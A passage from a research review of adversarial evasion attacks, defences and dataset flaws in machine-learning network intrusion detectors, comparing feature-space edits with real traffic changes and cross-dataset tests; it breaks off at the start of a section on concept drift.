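In the transfer test, the undefended detector still caught 95% of attacks, but its accuracy was low because it also flagged most benign traffic. AFP reduced the false alarms but increased the share of missed attacks from 5% to 58%. The paper's text reports 89.1% accuracy with AFP in this test, but its table reports 61.5%. The boundary test had only 100 records, so an accuracy of 90% means ten errors. If the detector missed almost every attack with AFP, the test contained at most about ten attacks. With so few attacks, a detection rate of exactly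 1% is impossible, and the detector probably caught none.

Ennaji and colleagues argue that misleading feedback will make attackers overconfident, so they take greater risks and expose themselves. That could happen, but the results do not include attackers who change their behaviour this way. The claim that AFP slows the detector only slightly is better supported, since it added at most about 6% to processing time.

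The paper's criticism of earlier work also applies to its own evaluation, which covers three types of attack, more than many studies do, but only one model and one dataset. It also does not test an attacker who knows about AFP. Because the noise has an average of zero, such an attacker could reduce its effect by repeating each probe and averaging the reactions. After n repetitions, the typical error in the average value of a field is ε/√(3n), or about 0.006 with ε = 0.11 and 100 repetitions. AFP's most useful effect may be that the extra probes take time and increase the risk of discovery.

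An informed attacker might also trigger AFP on purpose. In all three tests the detector missed more attacks with AFP than without it, so triggering the defence could help an intruder. An adaptive test would show whether this is a practical danger.

### What holds real attackers back

Real attackers often have less information than the simulated ones. Alatwi and Morisset point out that a detection system normally runs on a well-protected machine that few other devices can reach. An attacker has to query it slowly to avoid notice, perhaps over days or weeks, and usually cannot see its verdicts.

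In the TIKI-TAKA tests against undefended networks with two classes, a successful Pointwise example took 357 queries on average, a HopSkipJump example about 54,000 and a NES example about 95,000. At one query a minute, these searches would take about six hours, 38 days and 66 days, and each would produce a single altered flow.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can tell from the target machine's reply whether a flow passed the detection system. This is reasonable if the system blocks traffic. If it only receives a copy of the traffic and alerts an analyst, the target replies whatever the verdict, so the attacker learns nothing from the reply. A high success rate in a test where the attacker can query the system freely may therefore greatly overstate the danger to a network monitored this way.

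Transfer attacks need no feedback, and Alatawi's results show they can work well. They are less dependable when the surrogate differs from the target. In the TIKI-TAKA tests with two classes, 70% of the examples made for one network also fooled another, but only 22% transferred in the other direction. These networks had all been trained on the same data, which a real attacker would seldom have.

Secrecy and limited feedback can therefore make a weak detector harder to evade, but a defender can't count on either. An intruder might gain access to the system's logs or console. Alatwi and Morisset note that an attacker could also get the same commercial product and experiment on it with unlimited queries and no risk of discovery.

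## Tests that generate real network traffic

In most of the tests described so far, researchers fooled a detector by directly changing the numbers in its input. An intruder can change those numbers only by sending different traffic, so a laboratory result applies to a real network only if the altered record matches traffic that the intruder could have caused.

Researchers can make the alteration at three points, each closer to the intruder than the last.

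| What the researcher changes | What an intruder would need to do the same | What can go wrong with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Values in a flow record | Control of the detector or of the program that writes flow records | No traffic produces those values, or the traffic that does is no longer an attack |
| Packets in a saved recording | Control of the router, or a way to send exactly those packets | A real network would have delayed, lost or resent some of them |
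| The attacker's own actions, followed by a new recording | Only the machine the intruder already controls | The researcher can't choose the resulting values, and the change may not evade anything |

Editing recorded packets can produce unrealistic traffic, even though packets are what an intruder sends. If a researcher adds bytes to a few packets in a recording, the timing and order of the others don't change. On a live network they could, because the larger packets would use more bandwidth. Verkerken and colleagues point out that a researcher could send the edited packets from the attacker's machine and record what reaches the router. That would be a fair test, provided the intruder has the administrator rights that this kind of replay requires.

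### Requirements on a real change

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four requirements for an attack on real objects such as programs or traffic:

- The attacker must have some means of making the change.
- The altered object must still do its job, which researchers can check with tests.
- It must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
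- The change must survive any processing that takes place before the model receives its input.

Meeting these requirements usually alters more than the attacker intended. If z is the original object, T(z) the altered one and φ the function that computes features, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original record, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η (eta) is the side effect. The two-field detector from the theory section needs a score 2x₁ + x₂ of at least 1 to raise an alert, and lowering the first field of the record (0.6, 0.4) by 0.4 evaded it. Now suppose that the only real action that lowers the first field by 0.4 also raises the second by 0.3. The record becomes (0.2, 0.7), which scores 1.1 and triggers an alert. Side effects can also help the attacker, who usually can't calculate them in advance.

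Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real attack can exist only if some feasible change to the features would evade the model, and that such a change is enough if the attacker can produce every feasible change exactly. This second condition is roughly true of someone editing the pixels of an image, but not of someone sending packets.

A complete search that finds no evading change is useful to a defender because it rules out a real attack. But the search must cover every change the intruder could cause, not only small ones.

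They tested these ideas on Android malware, using about 170,000 apps. Their method copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The modified apps evaded both a well-known malware detector and a hardened version of it, which spread its weights more evenly over the features so that an attacker had to change more of them. That may not hinder an attacker much when one piece of copied code changes many features at once. Each modified app took minutes to produce on average.

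This test is direct evidence that a defence can fail against real objects, although the attacker knew everything about the detector. The result may not carry over to network traffic, because a malware writer controls the whole program file, while an intruder often controls only one end of a connection.

### Altered records that are not attacks

In their 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues learned traffic rules by starting with every rule of a simple form and discarding any that a genuine record broke. For example, a rule against combining a certain service with a certain protocol was kept if no genuine record combined them. On NSL-KDD, 5,330 rules remained. The researchers chose the most permissive kind of rule to give the attacker as much freedom as possible.

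After more than ten steps of PGD, at least 60% of the altered records broke a rule, and the share peaked at the 82% mentioned earlier. When the researchers learned the rules from one part of the data and checked them on another, only 1.7% of genuine records broke them. A filter that discarded rule-breaking records would therefore remove most PGD examples, but also about 170 of every 10,000 genuine records. It would do little against an intruder who sends real packets, because real packets automatically obey the network's true rules.

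The gain of up to 34% in accuracy under attack, mentioned earlier, comes from the phishing data, not the network data. The researchers tried to repair each rule-breaking record by changing up to a fifth of its fields, and they counted any record they could not repair as correctly classified. They could not repair about 40% of the PGD examples on the phishing data, so this way of counting may account for much of the gain.

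They also designed an attack that changes one influential field at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, and repair succeeded almost every time. Rules therefore hinder an attack that ignores them much more than one designed with them in mind.

In *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, Merzouk and colleagues similarly found that a large proportion of the records produced by leading attack methods were invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks. They checked the records against several consistency criteria.

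An altered attack record must obey every rule of the network, but it must also still describe an attack. *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) calls the first requirement validity and the second coherence. Suppose a researcher takes the record of a flood of 5,000 packets a second, lowers the rate to five, and updates every total and average to match. The new record is valid, because a machine could send such traffic, but it isn't coherent, because five packets a second are too few to flood anything. A detector that classifies the record as benign is right, but the experiment counts it as a successful evasion.

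Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) suspect that this happens often. In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, they applied two popular attack methods to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and suggest that the resulting errors may come from distortion of the traffic classes rather than real weaknesses in the detector. They urge extreme caution about any conclusion about robustness or defence drawn from edited features. Adversarial training on such examples could make the detector worse, because a model that learns to label five packets a second as a flood is likely to raise alerts on harmless traffic.

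Atif and Ali defend constrained feature edits as an established way to approximate realistic evasion without building the real attack. Their method moves only certain fields of each attack record towards the benign average, by a fraction between 0 and 1. Small fractions may resemble what a careful intruder would do. At 1, every attack record has the same values in those fields as the average benign flow, and it is hard to see what makes it an attack except its label.

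Some researchers still test attacks only by editing features. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) applied FGSM and PGD to ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from smart devices. Changes of 0.01 standard deviations cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%, while a convolutional network kept 95.5%. They recommend convolutional networks to practitioners.

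That advice is premature. The model's 30 fields include the flow's identifier, the protocol and the time of capture, all converted to numbers, and the attacks appear to have been able to change them. Protocol numbers are whole numbers, so real traffic cannot have one shifted by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that changes to features may not correspond to feasible changes to packets.

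### Changing what the attacker does

Verkerken and colleagues argue that a real intruder would first try something much simpler than any of these methods, such as running the same attack with a different option or tool. They call this a host-space perturbation, meaning any other set of actions that reaches the same goal from the same machines with no extra privileges. The change doesn't have to be small in the feature space, and it may not evade detection.

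To find out whether anyone had tested this, they collected 316 papers by following citations from six well-known works. A keyword search narrowed these to 201 papers on adversarial attacks against intrusion detection based on machine learning, which two researchers examined by hand. None had changed the attacker's actions on the host in the sense they define, and only 12 (about 6%) had collected original data from a real network.

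The nearest case was a 2024 study from the Sannio group that delayed traffic by changing the network settings of the attacker's machine. That requires administrator rights, and the study describes the attacker in too little detail to show whether they would have those rights. Verkerken and colleagues accept that their selection method may have missed some papers, but a few omissions would hardly change their overall finding. Most researchers work with public datasets from networks they can't access, so they have no host to run anything on.

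### One changed option

Their main experiment used a tool that guesses passwords on a remote-login server. Changing a single character in one of its options alters how the tool spreads its guesses over connections. This gives two versions of the attack, A and B.

They trained five kinds of detector on corrected versions of CICIDS-2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contain only version A. To obtain version B, they ran the tool in a simulated network modelled on the original ones. They also recorded both versions on a real home network with more than 35 active devices, using one laptop to attack another. Every detector caught more than 99% of the flows from the version it had trained on, with almost no false alarms. The table gives the share of flows it caught from the other version.

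| Detector | 2017 data, trained on A | 2017 data, trained on all attack types | 2018 data, trained on A | Home network, trained on A | Home network, trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
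| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In 17 of the 25 cases, the detector caught less than 1% of the unfamiliar version. But two detectors trained on version B at home caught all of version A, and the gradient-boosted trees caught nearly all of version B on the 2017 data.

That last success disappeared when the training data included every attack type in the 2017 dataset. The gradient-boosted trees fell from 98.6% to almost nothing, and the random forest from 49% to 7%. Verkerken and colleagues see this as a trade-off for covering a wider range of attacks. Another interpretation is that the models had never learned to recognise version B, and their boundaries happened to include those flows until the extra training data moved them.

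They also tried changes that require a more powerful attacker, and these had much milder effects. They ran version A under 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication, and in a separate test they ran it from a machine with a newer operating system. Nine of the ten detectors trained on the benchmarks still caught between 73% and 99% of the flows under the altered network conditions, and between 75% and 96% with the newer operating system. The tenth, the random forest trained on the 2018 data, caught none in either case.

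These milder results are also a check on the simulator. Most detectors recognised simulated traffic from version A, so simulation alone can't explain why they missed version B. But the random forest trained on the 2018 data caught no simulated traffic, even from version A, so its zero in the table may have little to do with the changed option. The home-network test avoids this problem because both versions came from the same real machines on the same day.

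Switching to a different password-guessing tool had mixed effects. With one alternative, the support vector machine and the neural network still caught at least 89% of flows on both benchmarks, while the three tree-based detectors caught about 2% or less. With another, eight of the ten detectors caught no more than about a third of flows. One other option in the original tool did not change the flow records, so it did not affect detection.

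The appendix reports tests on other attacks and models. On the 2017 data, all five detectors missed every flow from altered versions of a slow denial-of-service attack but caught 57% to 71% of flows from altered port scans, some of which closely resembled the scans in the training data. For automated probing of a website, they caught at most 20%, though it appears from the figures that the ordinary test set contained only about 21 such flows. An autoencoder, a recurrent neural network and a large language model (ChatGPT 5.4) each caught about 99% of password-guessing flows from version A and none from version B.

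They also used ACI-IoT-2023, the dataset behind Raj and colleagues' advice to prefer convolutional networks. A decision tree caught all of the altered password guessing, while the other four detectors, including a neural network, caught none of it. All five missed the altered denial-of-service attack. The neural network differed in design from the one Raj and colleagues recommend, and the dataset's documentation does not give the original attack commands, so some of the drop in detection may come from other differences in the set-up. Still, a ranking of models based on edited features may not hold when the attacker runs the attack differently.

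### Why editing the data did not reproduce the effect

Editing existing data to imitate the large effect of changing an option would take much less work than running the attack again. Verkerken and colleagues tried this with their home-network flows. Because the two versions of the attack make different numbers of guesses per connection, the researchers expected about a sixfold difference in packets. They multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated every dependent field so that the records broke no rule.

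They then gave the imitation records to detectors trained on the real version. These detectors had caught the real traffic almost every time, and would have done the same with a faithful imitation. The support vector machine and the neural network caught the imitations, but the three tree-based detectors caught none.

Packet totals differed by about 60% in one direction and 155% in the other, far less than a factor of six, probably because much of each flow is connection setup, which happens once however many guesses follow. Total duration differed by more than a factor of four and the average gap between replies by 92%, with no simple pattern linking them. Nobody could have worked out these numbers from a description of the option. The paper contradicts itself on which version had the longer flows, but the argument does not depend on this.

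Editing the packet recording would be no easier. The researcher would have to add or delete whole connections, including their handshakes and acknowledgements, and then guess which packets would have been lost and resent. Verkerken and colleagues see no feasible way to do this by hand.

A careful test can be wrong if its edited records fail to imitate the attack. Three detectors had trained on this version of the attack and caught nearly all of it, but someone who had only the edited records would have concluded that they missed it.

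### What happened to defended models

The detectors in the main experiments had no defence against evasion, so those results are indirect evidence about defences. Verkerken and colleagues later tested one defence by retraining each model with 80% of the flows from a given variant and testing it on the other 20%. Detection rose above 99.9%, with no loss on the original data.

This is direct evidence, and it is encouraging for a defender who has already recorded the variant. But the test flows came from the same runs of the same attack as the training flows, and the researchers did not test a retrained model on a variant left out of its training. The home-network results give little reason for optimism about such a test, because three of the five detectors failed on each version when trained on the other. Verkerken and colleagues say that one round of adversarial training can't protect against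 every variant. They add that training on all the variants of one attack might weaken a model against other attacks, although nobody has measured this.

In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) studied whether training on FGSM examples can harden a detector against an attack that alters real traffic. They used normal and denial-of-service traffic from a controlled testbed. They do not present FGSM training as a solution, and they call for more basic research on protecting detectors from such attacks.

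### Whether unrealistic tests exaggerate the danger

Researchers disagree about what this means for the hundreds of published tests on edited data. Some think the tests overstate the threat. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that ordinary tests do, sometimes greatly, after finding that the rules of a domain sometimes left only small, separate regions in which an altered record could exist. elShehaby and Matrawy go further and argue that evasion remains impractical (*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, 2023).

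The password-guessing results, however, suggest that standard tests can be too reassuring, since an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could change an option by chance. The detectors that Zaro tested also suggest this, because they coped with altered attacks but missed many from unfamiliar families.

A test can overstate the danger of evasion by including changes that no intruder could make, and understate it by leaving out changes that any intruder could make. Suppose a researcher finds edits that let 60 of 100 attack flows evade a detector, but only 10 of the edited flows could occur in real traffic. This kind of change then lets 10% of the attacks through, not 60%. The same test would also miss a different tool that might get 80 of the 100 attacks past the detector.

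The mismatch matters even more for defences. If a defence in this example blocks only the 50 impossible edits, the measured success rate falls from 60% to 10%. The defence would look excellent but make no difference to any intruder. A published drop in attack success is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which edits the defence stopped.

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed with botnet detectors that unrealistic examples can still be useful in training when they push the model in the same direction as realistic ones. Such examples also expose weaknesses in the model, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, 2026) treats successful edits as evidence of such a weakness, not as proof that matching traffic could exist.

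A researcher who generates real traffic has to run and record each attack, so they can try only a few dozen, whereas PGD can search a huge number of combinations for one that works. Even if the detector catches every attack they try, another might evade it. Verkerken and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by taking an edit that is known to evade the model and finding out which real actions could produce it, but they leave that problem to future work.

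## Tests across datasets and audits of the datasets

Most of the tests described so far changed the attack and kept the network the same. A cross-dataset test trains a detector on traffic from one network and tests it on traffic from another, with no attempt at evasion. The results matter because a defence against evasion can't fix a detector that already misses ordinary attacks on the network where it runs.

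### Swapping two datasets

In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained three common models on UNSW-NB15 and, separately, on TON_IoT, which contains traffic from smart and industrial devices. They tested each model on held-out records from the dataset it was trained on, then on the other dataset. The table shows the models' accuracy.

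| Model | UNSW-NB15 to itself | UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | TON_IoT to itself | TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1% | 38.1% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| Logistic regression | 89.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% | 38.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.5% | 25.9% | 77.3% | 36.6% |

According to the abstract, all the cross-dataset scores were below 40%, but logistic regression scored 77.8% in one direction. The precision and recall figures for that result imply that about 78% of the TON_IoT records were attacks and that the model raised alerts on almost all the benign ones too, so a detector that raised an alert on every record would have done just as well.

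The random forest did worse than guessing in both directions. By the same calculation, it caught 38% of the attacks in TON_IoT but raised alerts on about 62% of the benign traffic. In the other direction, it caught 53% of attacks and raised alerts on about 84% of benign traffic.

Some of the drop may come from the design of the test. Within each dataset, the models used every field, but across datasets they could use only the seven fields that both datasets share. Hossain and colleagues do not report how well the models perform within one dataset using only those seven fields, so the effect of losing fields cannot be separated from the effect of changing networks. They also do not say whether both datasets used the same numeric codes for protocols and services. A mismatch could help explain the worse-than-chance results.

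### Three industrial networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) avoided that problem in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* by using the same fields for every dataset. They trained four models small enough for cheap industrial hardware on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. They reduced each record to sixteen yes-or-no inputs covering the protocol, four TCP flags, and a broad category for each port. They also attacked each model with HopSkipJump, using 100 records from Edge-IIoTset.

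| Model | F1, training network | F1, Gotham | F1, WUSTL | Accuracy under HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 0.134 | About 50% |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 0.104 | About 6% |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.102 | About 50% |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 0.093 | About 6% |

Attacks made up 10.6% of the Gotham records and 7.3% of the WUSTL records, so flagging every record as an attack would score 0.19 and 0.14. None of the four models beat these scores on WUSTL, and only two clearly did on Gotham.

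The format limits how well any model can separate attacks from benign traffic. Sixteen inputs of this kind allow at most 1,024 different records, and only 64 for WUSTL, which has no data on TCP flags. Many attack and benign flows must therefore have identical records.

Hakim and colleagues also report that changing the test sample can reverse which network looks harder. WUSTL appeared easier than Gotham in samples they describe as balanced, but their scores imply that attacks made up about 37% of the WUSTL sample and 10% of the Gotham sample. F1 tends to rise with the share of attacks, which probably explains the reversal.

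One reason for the failure is that the decision tree relied most on whether a record had no destination port. This was true of 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training data, but only 0.42% of the attack traffic in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

Hakim and colleagues had grouped ports into broad categories to stop the models from memorising port numbers, but the five most important inputs were still all port categories. Together they accounted for 83% of total importance in the decision tree and 73% in the feed-forward network. It is unclear how much the grouping helped, because Hakim and colleagues do not report cross-network scores with exact port numbers. Leaving ports out may not be enough either. In a study they cite, Bilal and colleagues removed all addresses and ports, and F1 still fell by up to 30 points between datasets.

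### Two meanings of "generalise"

On Gotham, the feed-forward and recurrent neural networks did best, but they were also the easiest to fool with HopSkipJump. This shows that a model can perform well on other networks and still be easy to evade. It doesn't establish Hakim and colleagues' broader conclusion that robustness to evasion is unrelated to performance on other networks. They tested only four undefended models and attacked each once, and on WUSTL the decision tree was both the best detector and one of the more robust.

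A detector's performance on the training network poorly predicts how well it will handle altered copies of attacks it has seen, or traffic from a network it hasn't seen. The decision tree and the feed-forward network disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test records from the training network, but under attack the decision tree kept about half its accuracy and the feed-forward network kept almost none.

HopSkipJump searches for inputs that change the model's verdict, whether or not they occur in ordinary traffic. In this study it may have put fractions in yes-or-no fields, since the researchers describe no step to prevent that. Gotham supplies real records in different proportions. Because the two tests use different inputs, a model can pass one and fail the other. The Ben-David bound described earlier covers only the change of network.

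### Defences tested on more than one dataset

The studies by Hossain and Hakim are indirect evidence about defences. In Flood's direct test, described earlier, a model provably robust to small changes scored an F1 of only 0.58 on another dataset.

Jmila and Ibn Khedher (2022), in *Adversarial machine learning for network intrusion detection*, tested noise augmentation as a defence on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, using seven conventional classifiers and a deep neural network. They found that a classifier's robustness depended on the attack method, and that defenders have to trade some performance for robustness. Ennaji and colleagues, reviewing the study, write that the defence's effect varied between datasets and classifiers and that it reduced performance on UNSW-NB15, though they do not give a figure. The effect may vary between datasets because the same amount of noise can be harmless in one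 and hide a useful difference in another.

*Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (Chattopadhyay, Reti and Schotten, 2026) presents RSST-NIDS, a detector for networks where labelled attacks are scarce. It learns from a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled set that may contain attacks. To limit the effect of those attacks on training, it assigns its own labels to unlabelled traffic only when its confidence is high. It is also trained so that its internal representation changes slowly over time, but only for traffic that looks steadily benign.

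They trained RSST-NIDS on CICIDS2017 with 10% of the training data labelled, then tested it on two other datasets without further training. The table gives its AUC alongside those of an ordinary supervised model and the strongest competing method.

| Test data | Supervised Transformer | Strongest competing method | RSST-NIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.889 |
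| UNSW-NB15 | 0.765 | 0.814 | 0.847 |

All three got worse on unfamiliar data, but RSST-NIDS lost the least. Its lead over the supervised model was 0.03 on CICIDS2017 and more than 0.08 on the other two datasets, so testing only on CICIDS2017 would have understated its advantage. These results are much better than Hossain's or Hakim's. However, a defender would still have to find a suitable alert threshold on the new network, and AUC does not test this.

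Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested evasion by blending each attack record with a benign one:

x′ = α x_attack + (1 − α) x_benign, with α between 0.6 and 0.8

They report that AUC fell by less than 4% at α = 0.8. They treat this as the hardest setting, but by their formula it is the easiest, because the altered record keeps 80% of the attack. They give no figure for α = 0.6, where the record is 40% benign.

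Their explanation of why RSST-NIDS resists transfer attacks is also puzzling, because they say that a second copy of the model helps reject altered traffic, but elsewhere that this copy is not used once the detector is running. They don't report running the evasion test on the two unfamiliar datasets, so the study does not show how well RSST-NIDS would cope with an intruder who tries to evade it on a new network.

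### What the audits found

A detector trained on one dataset may score poorly on another because the two networks differ or because one of the datasets is faulty. Several researchers have therefore examined the datasets. In 2021, Engelen and colleagues found that CICIDS2017 contained miscalculated flow statistics and wrong labels. In 2022, Jacobs and colleagues found that models trained on CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 could rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that separate attacks from benign traffic in one dataset but are unrelated to how the attacks work.

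The problem extends beyond intrusion detection. Also in 2022, Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found that each had at least three of ten common mistakes, such as letting information from the test data influence training.

Flood, Engelen and others carried out the broadest audit of intrusion detection data. They compared flow records with the original packets in seven public datasets, which contain more than 65 classes of attack, and found six kinds of design flaw.

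| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little variety | All the denial-of-service attacks in CICIDS2017 target one web page |
| Fields that separate the classes for the wrong reason | In UNSW-NB15, a packet field seems to reveal which operating system a machine runs |
| Unclear labels | TON_IoT labels routine DNS look-ups as attacks |
| Wrong labels | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 labels whole stages of an infiltration as benign |
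| Attacks that never worked | The backdoor attacks in TON_IoT target closed ports |
| Variety caused by network faults | Machines resent more than 34% of TCP packets in Bot-IoT, when 3% is a usual maximum |

DNS look-ups made up 55% of the working flows in TON_IoT's denial-of-service class. When Hossain and colleagues trained and tested a random forest on TON_IoT, they found that DNS fields were among its most important features. Some of the model's 99.8% accuracy may therefore reflect the labelling rather than an ability to recognise attacks.

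Flood also trained a random forest on one field at a time to separate each attack class from the other traffic. For 38 of the 65 classes with a usable result, the best single field gave an F1 of at least 0.95. Only one of twelve mostly non-synthetic datasets from other subjects had such a field. The intrusion datasets were also much simpler than the MNIST digits, a common easy test, on a separate measure of how strongly fields depend on one another.

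The most useful field could differ between datasets even for the same attack. The sender's initial TCP window size identified the Hulk attack almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but a random forest using the same field identified no Hulk flows in CICIDS2017.

Such flaws can make a complicated detector look necessary. LUCID, a neural network for detecting denial-of-service attacks, takes 100 numbers from the first ten packets of a flow. It was 99.7% accurate on CICIDS2017, but so was a random forest that used three simple fields. A likely reason is that the attack flows had the same target, and about 97% of them received nearly the same number of bytes in reply. When Flood trained LUCID on CICIDS2017 and tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, LUCID's F1 score was only 0.54.

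The audit also covered 38 papers, mostly from leading conferences, that used these datasets. By Flood's classification, 33 of them fully assumed that the labels were clear and correct, and 28 assumed that no field gave attacks away for the wrong reason. The paper that introduced BARS, the certification method described earlier, made both assumptions. Flood inferred these assumptions from the papers' methods, and a second researcher checked only a quarter of the papers, so the exact counts depend on judgement. A paper's conclusion may also be correct even if one of these assumptions is wrong.

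### How a shortcut distorts robustness

The operating-system shortcut in UNSW-NB15 involves each packet's time to live (TTL), a number that the sender's operating system sets and each router on the way lowers by one. The benign and malicious traffic involved different mixes of operating systems, so their TTL values rarely overlapped. TTL and protocol alone could separate the two kinds of traffic with 98% accuracy.

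Flood used this shortcut to check a published evasion test. Sheatsley and colleagues had designed AJSMA, a white-box attack that follows rules about which records are valid. Flood's alternative needed no access to the model. It changed every attack record to the UDP protocol and gave it the TTL values of benign traffic. AJSMA's rules allow these changes. The table compares the success rates.

| Target | AJSMA | Flood's simple change |
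|---|---|---|
| The neural network used to prepare the examples | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 17% | 100% |

Flood could not reproduce the original models exactly, so the comparison is approximate. Real attacks would also often stop working if an intruder switched them from TCP to UDP. But the result shows that evasion on this dataset can be trivial for reasons unrelated to the attack method or the attacks. A defence that protects those two fields could look far more valuable than it would be on another network.

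A shortcut can also make a detector look robust when it isn't. Suppose a detector checks only TTL and catches 98 of 100 attacks in the laboratory. A tester then changes the duration, packets and bytes of each attack but leaves TTL alone, assuming an intruder can't control it. The detector still catches 98 because the changes don't affect the field it uses.

On a real network, the intruder may be using an ordinary office computer whose TTL values look like everyone else's. The detector then misses the attack even though nobody has tried to evade it. The same detector would have failed the laboratory test completely if the tester had allowed TTL to change. Its robustness score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the perturbation set includes changes to TTL.

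Defences may even make this mistake more likely. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on fields that the simulated attacker can change, which could make it rely more on shortcuts in the fields that stay fixed. Removing changeable fields could have the same effect. The high scores that elShehaby and Matrawy obtained on UNSW-NB15 with hard-to-change fields therefore need testing on another network.

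Repetition probably inflates robustness scores too. If an attack class contains thousands of almost identical flows, a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test data. Adversarial examples made from them will often be similar too, so a retrained model may detect them through memorisation. Flood's audit did not measure how much shortcuts or repetition inflate published robustness scores, and that would be hard to estimate without repeating the original experiments.

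### How much better data and local training can recover

Possible remedies for these failures include corrected datasets, shared formats and training on the new network. Correcting a dataset can help a great deal, as Flood and Engelen showed with CADE, the detector of unfamiliar traffic classes described earlier. Its designers had left the capture time among its inputs. The attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 took place in short periods, so the time could help identify them. Flood and Engelen repeated the experiment with and without that field, on the original data and on a corrected version. The table gives the F1 scores.

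| Attack left out of training | Original data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, with time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With corrected data and no time field, CADE detected Hulk and infiltration almost perfectly and failed completely only on SSH password guessing. These results in the table are more encouraging than Flood's statement that performance was severely worse in every version except the original. The time field had provided a shortcut that hid both CADE's weakness on SSH password guessing and the harm done by errors in the data.

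Correcting the data does not prevent detectors from performing worse on a different network, however. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed mislabelled sections, duplicates, addresses, ports and times before training, but the AUC of RSST-NIDS still fell from 0.973 to 0.847 on UNSW-NB15.

Shared flow formats make cross-dataset tests possible, but the same value can mean different things on different networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues extracted 78 fields with the same program from all three datasets, and their detectors kept a useful part of their performance. Hakim's models also used the same sixteen inputs across datasets, but they failed. A richer format may help, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. According to Flood, work on standard formats has focused more on which fields are practical to collect than on how those fields relate to attacks.

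A defender can also supply knowledge that the data lacks. Flood's global rules, which raised F1 on another dataset to 0.91, also helped a model detect a type of attack it had not been trained on. A model trained only on denial-of-service attacks had an F1 of 0.45 on SSH password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and training with the rules raised this to 0.89. The rules reduced accuracy on the training data from above 99% to between 88% and 96%, but some of the lost accuracy had probably come from overfitting.

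The most direct remedy is to train on traffic from the new network. Hakim and colleagues tried this on Gotham, with very uneven results. The decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64 after they added 14,805 labelled records, but smaller samples did not help. The recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.43 with 14,805. The feed-forward network improved only from 0.26 to 0.29, and the convolutional network did not improve at all.

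The decision tree's result is not directly comparable with the others, because the tree was retrained on all its old data plus the new records, while the neural networks were trained further on the new records alone. Hakim and colleagues say this difference may explain a substantial part of the tree's recovery. The amount of labelling is also a serious obstacle, since the larger sample probably contained about 1,500 labelled attack records and few defenders have that many from their own network.

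Singla and colleagues designed a method to adapt with fewer labels, using about 100 records of a new attack class and its benign background. When Flood repeated the experiment on UNSW-NB15, the method raised accuracy from 82.0% to 88.0%. But many of the supposedly new attacks were almost identical to attacks in the original training data. After Flood removed the overlapping records and the suspicious fields, the method reached 83.5%, while an ordinary model trained for longer reached 84.4%.

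Unlabelled local traffic is easier to collect, but an intruder may already be present in it. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues made 15% of the unlabelled training data malicious, the AUC of RSST-NIDS fell to 0.93. The detector kept the loss fairly small by using less of the unlabelled data. The malicious records came from the researchers' simulation, so an intruder who knew the selection rules might do more damage.

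None of these adaptation experiments tested evasion after the model had adapted. Further training on a new network could weaken the protection that adversarial training gave on the old one, or leave it intact. The test would be quick, since the slowest of Hakim's models took 85 seconds to train and the evasion test used only 100 records.

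## Tests over time as networks and attacks change

Even on the network that supplied its training data, a detector can get worse over time because of concept drift. If P(x, y) is the probability of seeing a flow with features x and correct label y, drift means that P(x, y) differs between two times. It has two parts,

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

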